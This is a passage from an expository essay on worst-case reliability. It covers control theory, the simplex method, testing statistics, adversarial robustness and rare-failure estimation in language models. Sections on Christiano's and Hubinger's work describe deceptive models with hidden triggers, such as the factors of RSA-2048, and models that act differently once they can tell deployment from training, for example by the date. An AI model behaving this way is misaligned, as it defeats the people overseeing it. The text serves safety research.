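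An acceptable controller for the same system does exist, but optimising for the average does not find it. A simple controller that responds to the error and its rate of change can keep the system stable at any gain above a third of the assumed value, although it is more sensitive to measurement noise.

H-infinity design, developed in the 1980s, starts from a worst-case limit on how large the error can be relative to the disturbance, whatever form the disturbance takes. An engineer can also protect against a wrong gain by treating modelling mistakes as a kind of disturbance. For a standard linear system, a calculation not much longer than LQG's either produces a controller that meets the limit or shows that none exists.

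Finding the best level by bisection takes several rounds of this calculation, while an engineer who only has to meet a fixed requirement needs one. Satisficing for the worst case is therefore less work than optimising for it, even when no controller meets the requirement.

### The simplex method

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no method is fast on every instance unless P = NP, but some method may still be fast on nearly every instance that people need to solve. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented for linear programs, shows how much a method's worst-case speed can differ from its usual speed.

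The permitted choices in a linear program form a solid with flat faces, and if there is a best choice, one can usually be found at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges, using a pivot rule to choose each edge, until no move improves the result. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, write that since people began using the method in 1948, the number of steps it takes in practice has been roughly proportional to the size of the problem.

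In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs from distorted d-dimensional cubes on which the simplex method, using Dantzig's original pivot rule, visits all 2^d corners. With 50 variables this takes about 10^15 steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second. Researchers have since found similar constructions for almost every major pivot rule. Linear programming is still tractable because other methods are fast on every instance, so a user who needs a guarantee on the worst case can choose one of those.

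Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s tried to explain why the simplex method is usually fast by calculating its average number of steps on random linear programs. The averages were low, but real linear programs have a structure that random ones lack, so it was unclear how much the results explained.

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 as a compromise between the average and the worst case. It starts with any linear program, scaled so that its numbers are not too large, and adds a small random error, with standard deviation σ, to every number in the constraints. The expected number of steps is the average over these errors, and the smoothed complexity is the largest such average over all starting programs. If σ is very large, the errors outweigh the original numbers and the result is an ordinary average. As σ approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary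 worst case.

The table gives the main term of each of three upper limits on the number of steps, for a program with d variables and n constraints. The last column shows how much each limit grows if the errors become 100 times smaller.

| Analysis | Limit on the number of steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng, 2001 | σ^−30 d^55 n^86 | 10^60 times |
| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2023 | σ^−1.5 d^3.25 (log n)^1.75 | 1,000 times |
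| Bach and Huiberts, 2025 | σ^−0.5 d^2.75 (log n)^1.75 | 10 times |

All three analyses use a version of the method that starts at the best corner for a different goal and gradually changes that goal into the real one. The corners it visits lie on the outline of a two-dimensional shadow of the solid, so the number of corners in the shadow limits the number of steps. Earlier analyses used a fixed starting goal, so the shadow could fall at an angle that gave it many corners. Bach and Huiberts choose the starting goal at random, which makes such an angle unlikely.

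They also proved that this dependence on σ is nearly the best possible. For some linear programs with very many constraints, even the shortest path along the edges between two corners usually has length of order σ^−0.5, up to logarithmic factors, and no pivot rule can take fewer steps than the shortest path.

One argument for smoothed analysis is that real data usually contain small measurement errors, so the carefully constructed programs that make the simplex method slow are unlikely to arise by accident. This is less convincing for linear programs in which many numbers are exactly zero because two quantities are unrelated, since the analysis adds errors to those zeros too. Smoothed analysis also gives no guarantee for a particular program whose numbers are exact. For example, Dantzig's rule takes about 10^15 steps on Klee and Minty's original 50-variable program.

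## Why a worst-case guarantee is harder to check

The delivery firm needed about 26,500 simulated weeks to estimate its average excess, however many customers it had. That number comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose a payoff always lies between 0 and 1, and someone averages it over n randomly drawn circumstances. The chance that this average misses the true one by ε or more is at most

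2e^(−2nε²)

For a margin of 0.01 and a chance of 5%, the sample size n is about 18,400. The formula does not include the number of possible circumstances, so the same sample size is enough whether there are a thousand or 21 trillion.

A small random sample can't guarantee the worst case. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on exactly one of its N possible inputs. A tester who tries n different inputs, chosen at random, finds the error with probability n/N, so a 95% chance of finding it requires trying 95% of the inputs. If each input is a list of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, that takes about a million runs. With 40 questions, it takes about a trillion, but 18,400 runs would still be enough to estimate the program's share of right answers.

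### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system passes all of 3,000 random trials. If it failed with probability p on each trial, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − p)^3,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number of trials without a failure, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

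Trials without failures limit only the average failure rate under the distribution the trials were drawn from, and do not show that the worst case is acceptable. They can support a guarantee for most circumstances, and some design methods obtain such a guarantee by imposing a requirement on a random sample of circumstances.

How often people will use a system determines whether a limit on its failure rate is enough. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Yet it has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 trials, and a 37% chance of passing a million.

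| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Expected failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Even when the expected number of failures is one, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in a billion uses is at most 5% needs about 58 billion trials without a failure, or 58 trials for every use.

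The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volume in the same way, using three definitions of failure. The strictest covers only harmful answers, and the broadest also includes gibberish and failures to refuse.

When a harmful outcome takes several steps, the same test results can support a much stronger guarantee if the agent loses its progress each time it fails a step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers divide the task into steps and start the agent several times at the beginning of each. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails all ten trials at each one. If every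 failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% in a run of up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than it was in the tests, which the tests cannot confirm.

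### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for a critical system in a civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not think this excessive. They noted that at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from a single system, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

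In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. If a system is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli wrote that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

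Fixing bugs during testing shortens the wait, but not nearly enough, because the common bugs show up first and each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the failure rate needed for a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

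Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes only 1.3 years. A flight-control system receives inputs far too often for this exception to apply. Ashmore (2014) was somewhat more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

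Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Some inputs are harder than others, so the versions can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and do so independently, both fail together on one in a million. Suppose instead that 1% of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each still fails on one input in 1,000, but both fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Both 1993 papers concluded from experiments that independence was not a safe assumption.

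Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should believe after a perfect test. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who already trusts the developers can start from a stronger belief, but needs evidence for that trust too. By a similar calculation, a team whose last ten products all met the requirement has about a 92% chance of meeting it again, which is far from the certainty the requirement calls for, even though the team's record is excellent.

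In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier conclusion and found it still valid, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Such tests raise the question of whether the test equipment is itself reliable, including the part that judges which answers are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, writing that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

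### Searching for failures

Machine learning adds a difficulty, because the inputs a system receives in use may differ from those in its tests. In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how to train a model that never fails catastrophically, even on inputs unlike its training data. He discussed three techniques that go beyond sampling: adversarial search, verification and transparency.

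Christiano was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. He hoped to combine high average performance with a modest requirement that the model meets on every input. A model that made an honest mistake or did nothing would still meet that requirement. Hare's rule for a just society combines the same two things.

In adversarial search, a second program looks for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer adds them to the training data. Redwood Research later tried this on a writing task, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A search that finds no failures proves very little, because the remaining failures may just take longer to find. In Christiano's example, a model's Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The 20th failure takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, so doubling the computation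 yields about one more failure. The model will encounter far more situations in deployment than in training. If it encounters a thousand times as many, about ten failures will appear that the developer never found.

### Proving that there are none

Verification means proving that no permitted input makes the model fail. It requires an exact definition of failure, called a specification, and a proof that someone can find in a reasonable time.

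Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the second requirement is difficult for a common type of neural network. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If one knows which units are passing on zero, the rest of the calculation is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. But a network with 300 units has 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and a proposed solution is easy to check.

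Anyone can check whether an input makes the network fail by running the network on it once. There may be no equally short way to confirm that no such input exists. If every safe network had a short proof of its safety, there would also be a short proof whenever an instance of an NP-complete problem has no solution, and most computer scientists doubt this.

As with the simplex method, a bad worst case does not make every instance hard. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of 300-unit networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Their method skips most of the patterns by showing that large groups of them cannot occur.

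For larger networks, a common method calculates a guaranteed range for each unit, one layer at a time. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two units both output x, and the network's payoff is 5 plus the first unit minus the second. The payoff is always 5, but a method that treats the two units separately uses only the fact that each lies between 0 and 1, so it gives a payoff range of 4 to 6. This range proves that the payoff never drops below 3, but not that it never drops below 4.5, although both statements are true. Allowing impossible cases, such as the first unit being 0 while the second is 1, makes the proof quick but the result weaker.

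Christiano described verification in a similar way. The obvious way to prove that an adversary will find no failures is to show that the model behaves well on every input, one by one, but there are far too many inputs. Allowing the adversary some attacks that no real input could produce can make the proof much shorter, provided that the model withstands those attacks too.

Researchers have gone furthest with image recognition. In 2024 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported a method for training networks that are easier to certify, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network labelled about 80% of the test photographs correctly. For about 63%, they could prove that the label would stay correct if no colour value changed by more than 2/255 of its full range. For changes of up to 8/255, they trained another network, which labelled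 about 53% correctly, and they could prove this for about 35%. Each proof covers every permitted change to one photograph, but the 63% is an average over the test photographs, so it doesn't guarantee a correct label on a new one.

The specification for these photographs is easy to write, because it requires only that a tiny change to the picture not change the label. An exact definition of a catastrophic action by an AI system is much harder to write. Christiano thought this problem seemed more likely to be unfixable than the difficulty of finding a proof. One of his suggestions was to use a trusted model of an overseer as the specification, which could be slow because the developer would need it only during training.

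A commenter objected that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, while consulting an overseer would be very expensive. The commenter also expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model, and the ratio to grow in more complex environments.

Christiano replied that this might not hold for every property. If a random model already has the property, or any model needs only a small change to acquire it, while the task takes nearly all of the model's capacity, then verification might add little to the computation needed for training. The two-unit network shows why an easy property can help. It met the threshold of 3 by a wide margin, so a crude range was enough to verify it. But Christiano argued only that verification can require this little extra computation, and not every property may be easy in this sense.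 A limit on a drone's turning speed plausibly is, but it is less clear that never deceiving anyone is.

### Looking inside the model

Transparency means understanding how a model reaches its outputs, so that someone can predict failures that tests have not triggered. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems and remove any who refuse. After a few generations, every human solves every problem. The aliens might conclude from this behaviour alone that humans will always do so. If they could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that many work only from fear and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

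He gave a reason to think that malign failures would leave traces. Training makes a part of a model intelligent only by improving what that part does on the training data, so a part that is never active during training cannot become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it has to use parts that were active during training. A researcher could study those parts on ordinary training data, without having to find the input that causes the failure.

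The commenter thought that transparency tools could add safety but not guarantee it, because nobody could be sure that the tools would detect every kind of failure. Christiano acknowledged that if developers repeatedly train away the failures their tools detect, the remaining failures may be ones the tools cannot detect.

Evan Hubinger combined adversarial search with transparency in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), building on a proposal by Christiano. His hardest case for an ordinary search is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knows the factors, so no adversary can write the input that triggers the failure. If someone publishes them, the model will be able to verify them with a single multiplication.

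Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe an input without producing it. For example, the adversary can propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates the probability that the model will receive such an input in use, and the probability that it would behave unacceptably if it did. The product of the two is approximately the risk from that description, and training penalises the model for this risk. In Christiano's original version, a developer had to exclude unfair descriptions, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Hubinger's version gives such descriptions little weight if the overseer thinks matching inputs are very unlikely.

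This removes the need to find the input, but the overseer then has to predict the model's behaviour without seeing it. Hubinger expected that prediction to depend on good transparency tools and on an overseer that the model cannot fool. The overseer would be an enhanced version of the model, with human help at least in the early stages, so the method could fail if the model were already deceptive.

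Hubinger also considered a model that misbehaves at random, with the same small probability at every step. If the developer starts with no view of that probability and the model behaves acceptably for m training steps, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in n later steps is n/(m + n + 1). This is essentially Littlewood and Strigini's formula, counted in steps instead of hours. With a billion steps of training and a million of use, the chance is about 0.1%, and with equal numbers of each it is about one half. But the calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish training from use, and a deceptive model might tell them apart by something as simple as the date.

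### Estimating how rare a failure is

Even if a developer can accept a failure rate of one in a billion, plain sampling is too slow to measure a rate that low. Importance sampling reduces the work by testing dangerous cases more often and then correcting for how rare they are. Suppose a certain word appears in one request in a million, and a model fails on half the requests that contain it. A tester could try 100 such requests, see about 50 failures, and estimate an overall rate of one in two million. But if the model also fails whenever it sees a second word, which appears in two requests in a million, and the tester doesn't know to test that word, the true rate is five times the estimate.

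Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on small language models by estimating the probability that a random input would make the model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They first ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

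Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a method that extrapolates from the model's internal calculations. The second method records the model's internal state on each run, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n runs into n² artificial cases, on the assumption that the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate on average, but it has to find inputs that produce the rare output, so it shares the weakness of adversarial search. Such inputs can be practically impossible to find even when their probability is easy to estimate. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. A random input has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of giving a chosen result, but finding an input that does so is practically impossible.

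In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searching for inputs often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, because the search never finds an input that produces them. Their alternative method starts from the model's internal states and approaches the rare output in stages. If each of eight stages has a probability of one in ten, the output has a probability of one in 100 million. The staged method often did better than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, the extrapolation could do better, because its estimates tended to be too high.

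Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that normally gets a good answer can occasionally get a bad one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% received at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each. To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

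In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the tests where they could best check the answers, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. It can start without any examples of the failure. The larger of their two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the method required so many runs.

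Some failures are easier to measure because they cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, 82% of a model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million ordinary runs. By concentrating on the inputs that caused errors, they reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156, though failures on the problems they studied were more common than one in 100,000.

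Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from small tests to large deployments. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce a bad answer, and used the ten riskiest to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. For requests seeking dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, but noted that an adversary may change tactics after seeing how the model responds.

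## What happened when neural networks were trained for the worst case

A neural network that labels 95% of a set of photographs correctly can get nearly all of them wrong after someone alters each one too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have known this since at least 2014. Image recognition has become a popular test of worst-case training because the average result is already good and the alterations a network has to withstand are easy to define.

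### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its average loss. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training adds a search to each round:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. For each picture, search for the permitted change that raises the loss most.
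3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the changed pictures, and return to step 1.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described this as a min-max problem and traced the idea back to Wald. In terms of payoffs, the aim is to find the weights θ with the highest value of

E [ min f(θ, x + δ) ]

Here x is a randomly drawn picture, and the minimum is over every permitted change δ. The formula takes the worst case over changes but the average over pictures, a kind of compromise that Steinhardt thought reasonable in 2021. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly under every permitted change.

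The search in step 2 could stop at a change that is far from the worst. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The searches found different changes with nearly the same loss, which suggests that a single search usually gets close to the worst case. This result doesn't rule out a much worse change that is hard to find.

Step 3 relies on a classical theorem. If the loss is smooth enough, adjusting the weights to reduce it at the worst change also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and min-max problems can be intractable, but the loss still fell steadily during training.

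Progress in training doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. Mądry and colleagues also trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A small network could learn to read the digits with ordinary training, but with adversarial training it ended up giving the same answer for every picture. No change to a picture can alter that answer, but it is right for only about one digit in ten. The forecaster who always says ½ has the same problem. Larger networks could resist changes to the pictures and still read the digits.

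### Accuracy with and without an opponent

The best MNIST network of 2017 classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% under the strongest test that Mądry and colleagues tried, in which each pixel could change by up to 30% of the range from black to white.

The photographs in CIFAR-10 were much harder, even though no colour value could change by more than 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Adversarial training produced a network with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 45.8% under the strongest test. The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs with ordinary training.

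RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of tests on every network and records the results of stronger tests when researchers find them. In April 2026, its top entry for CIFAR-10 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The figures below are for changes of up to 8/255.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
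|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Training for the worst case now lowers standard accuracy by about 1 percentage point, down from nearly 8. Robust accuracy has risen by 30 points, but the best network still fails on about a quarter of the photographs. A user who needs 90% accuracy can choose from many of these networks if nobody alters the photographs, but from none if somebody does. Only five entries on the leaderboard reach even 70% on altered photographs.

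The true robust accuracy may be lower than these figures, because a better search might find changes that the tests missed. One entry scored 75.28% on the standard tests, more than the top-ranked network, but only 73.10% on a test adapted to its design. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Methods that prove robustness give figures that no later test can reduce, but those figures are much lower.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data to forecast how far this approach could raise robust accuracy. They predicted that it would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used for their best network. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

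In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the altered photographs. In about one photograph in ten, the change had made the original label a poor description, so that people no longer saw a horse, for example, in a picture labelled "horse". For those photographs, a network that agrees with people counts as wrong. The remedy is an uncertainty set that leaves out changes that alter what the picture shows.

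### Too few examples

Three theoretical papers from 2018 gave different explanations of why robust accuracy is so much lower than standard accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, attributed the gap to a shortage of data. In their model, each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The classes have opposite patterns, and each input is its class's pattern plus a lot of random noise.

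A single labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. The learner uses the example as a template and checks whether each new input resembles it or its opposite. Both the template and the new input are mostly noise, but because their noise is unrelated, it largely cancels out over many numbers, while the shared pattern adds up.

An opponent can shift every number in the new input slightly, in whichever direction makes it look less like the template. These shifts add up, and if the template is mostly noise, they outweigh the pattern. Averaging many examples gives a cleaner template. For a fixed permitted change, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of d, so inputs with 100 times as many numbers need about ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is close to the minimum for any learning method. With far fewer examples, the robust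 error is about ½, no better than giving every input the same label.

Experiments also suggested that robustness requires more data. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network resisted nearly every adversarial change to the photographs it had trained on, but its robust accuracy on new ones was only 47%. A large gap between performance on training photographs and on new ones is a common sign of too little data.

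The model also helps explain the better results on MNIST. Most pixels in those pictures are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each pixel to black or white removes many small changes. In a version of the model where each number has only two values, one example is again enough for a learner that rounds its inputs.

Some of the extra data can come without labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into mistakes on unaltered inputs and changes in the model's answer when someone alters the input. A developer can measure the second part without labels.

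Later results support the data explanation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and each of RobustBench's top five entries also uses at least 50 million synthetic ones. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. However, their forecast suggests that current methods would need far too much data and computation to close the gap.

### Two goals in conflict

More data would not help if no classifier could be both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem for which no classifier can be both. The classifier must choose between two labels using one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue points to the right label 95% of the time. Each weak clue is right only about 51% of the time, but the average of all the weak clues is right about 99.9% of the time.

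An opponent who can shift each clue slightly can make the weak clues point the wrong way, and averaging them then gives the right answer only about 0.1% of the time. The same shift is too small to reverse the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an opponent.

A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, for the following reason:

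1. The strong clue is misleading in 5% of cases. To make at most 1% errors overall, the classifier must be right in at least four fifths of these cases, which means following the weak clues when the two kinds disagree.
2. In the other 95% of cases, the strong clue is right. The opponent reverses the weak clues, so the input looks just like one with the opposite label and a misleading strong clue.
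3. The classifier follows the weak clues here too, and is now wrong at least four fifths of the time. It can be right in at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%.

The few cases left out of step 3 don't raise this limit. At 96% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 76%. In this problem, a user can get 95% on both measures but not 96% on both, however much data there is.

Tsipras and colleagues saw signs of the same conflict in real pictures. Adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets.

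Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image categories are too far apart for the conflict to be unavoidable. In CIFAR-10, any two training photographs from different categories differ by at least 21% of the range in at least one colour value. A permitted change moves each value by only about 3%, so an altered photograph still differs from every photograph in another category by at least 18% on some value. A classifier that picks the category of the closest training photograph would therefore classify all of these photographs correctly, altered or not. The three other collections they measured also had wide gaps between categories, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

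This argument shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the photographs in these collections, but not how to find one that works on new photographs, because using the rule requires knowing every picture that belongs to each category. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that photographs outside the collections might lie closer together, though they expected this to be rare. They blamed current training methods for the gap, and found that dropout, a common technique for improving results on new data, raised both standard and robust accuracy.

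Their conclusion is compatible with the finding that people misread one altered photograph in ten. The closest-photograph rule would still label an altered photograph of a horse as a horse, even if it no longer looked like one to anybody.

Results on RobustBench also give some reason to doubt that the conflict is large. Two entries that combine several networks have standard accuracies above 95%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's on the same list, and robust accuracies of about 68% and 70%. A conflict might still appear at higher levels of robustness.

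### A robust classifier that nobody can find

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) showed that a classifier can exist, and the data can be sufficient to identify it, without any practical way of computing it. They also argued against the data explanation.

Suppose at least one of N candidate classifiers is robust. A learner with unlimited time can test every candidate against every permitted change to every example and keep the one with the fewest failures. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of N, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of examples. Schmidt's model has about 2^d possible patterns, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. Robustness requires more examples than standard accuracy does, but not impossibly many.

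The difficulty is the time needed to test all the candidates. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and 2^3,072 is about 10^925. For Schmidt's model there is a shortcut, since averaging the examples gives a good template. Bubeck and colleagues constructed another task for which they proved that a large class of methods has no shortcut. In that task:

- a simple method quickly learns a classifier with good standard accuracy;
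- a robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it;
- any method that uses only averages over the data needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with d to find a robust classifier.

One example of an average over the data is how often a feature occurs together with a label. Most standard training methods use only such averages, but some don't. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) closed much of this gap in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* by proving a similar result under a standard assumption from cryptography. In their task, the robust classifier could withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves but was still infeasible to learn.

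Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is like them. For photographs, the data explanation has more direct support, because networks do much better on the pictures they were trained on than on new ones, and extra data has helped. But Bubeck's results show that we may be unable to find a good classifier even when we have enough data and know that one exists.

### Low stakes and high stakes

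How much worst-case failures matter depends on how much harm a single failure can do. In 2021 Christiano called a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average performance over a long period. For example, a good average is enough for a system that recommends films, because its developers can collect its mistakes and retrain it before the harm adds up. If a system can transfer all of a company's money, the setting is high-stakes, because a single failure may be catastrophic and retraining the system afterwards comes too late.

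In 2022, Redwood Research ran an experiment as practice for high-stakes settings, using a kind of failure that was easy to recognise and did no real harm. A language model generated continuations of a piece of writing, and a second model, the classifier, was supposed to reject every continuation that described an injury. Contractors looked for injury descriptions that the classifier failed to reject, and the researchers added these to its training data. The researchers also built a tool that helped the contractors find failures faster.

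The classifier gave each continuation a risk score, and the filter rejected any that scored above a threshold. The researchers found that they could set this threshold very conservatively without making the accepted text noticeably worse. False alarms did little harm because the first model could generate another continuation. The researchers had to check quality as well as safety, because a filter that rejected everything would never let an injury through but would be useless.

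Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a failure, and it did not reduce performance on ordinary text.

| Contractors' method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

At 26 minutes per failure, someone using the tool would still find about 18 in an eight-hour day, compared with about 37 before training. That is a large improvement if the aim is to slow down an opponent, but the classifier was still unacceptable if the aim is for it never to fail. The researchers measured the improvement against the kinds of attack they had trained on, so it gives little information about other kinds.

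Commenting on this project in the 2021 discussion, before the results came out, Steinhardt said he expected that making language models fully robust would be impossible with the techniques then available. The results agree with his prediction but don't prove it, because other techniques might have worked better. They are also consistent with Christiano's idea that some requirements are easier than others, since a conservative filter was easy to achieve but a perfect one was not achieved.

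### Consistency in current language models

The language models of 2026 are far more capable than those in Redwood's experiment, but the best still make occasional mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of four variants of one task. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

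The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A model passed a family of four question variants only if it answered all four correctly on repeated tries. By this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They could solve every family when given several chances, so these failures show inconsistency more than a lack of ability.

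Most of the drop comes from requiring every answer to be right. Two tries at each of four variants make eight answers, and a model that is right 97% of the time would get all eight right only 78% of the time if its errors were independent. The real average is higher than 78%, even though the test may require more than eight answers, which suggests that the errors cluster on particular questions. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that more than half of all wrong answers involved miscounting objects or misjudging a position, direction or path.

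These percentages don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the exam is harder than a random selection of easy questions would be. Kelly and colleagues wrote the first question of each family in May and June 2026, and kept it only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Models have improved quickly on the exam, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes the progress over the previous six months as significant.

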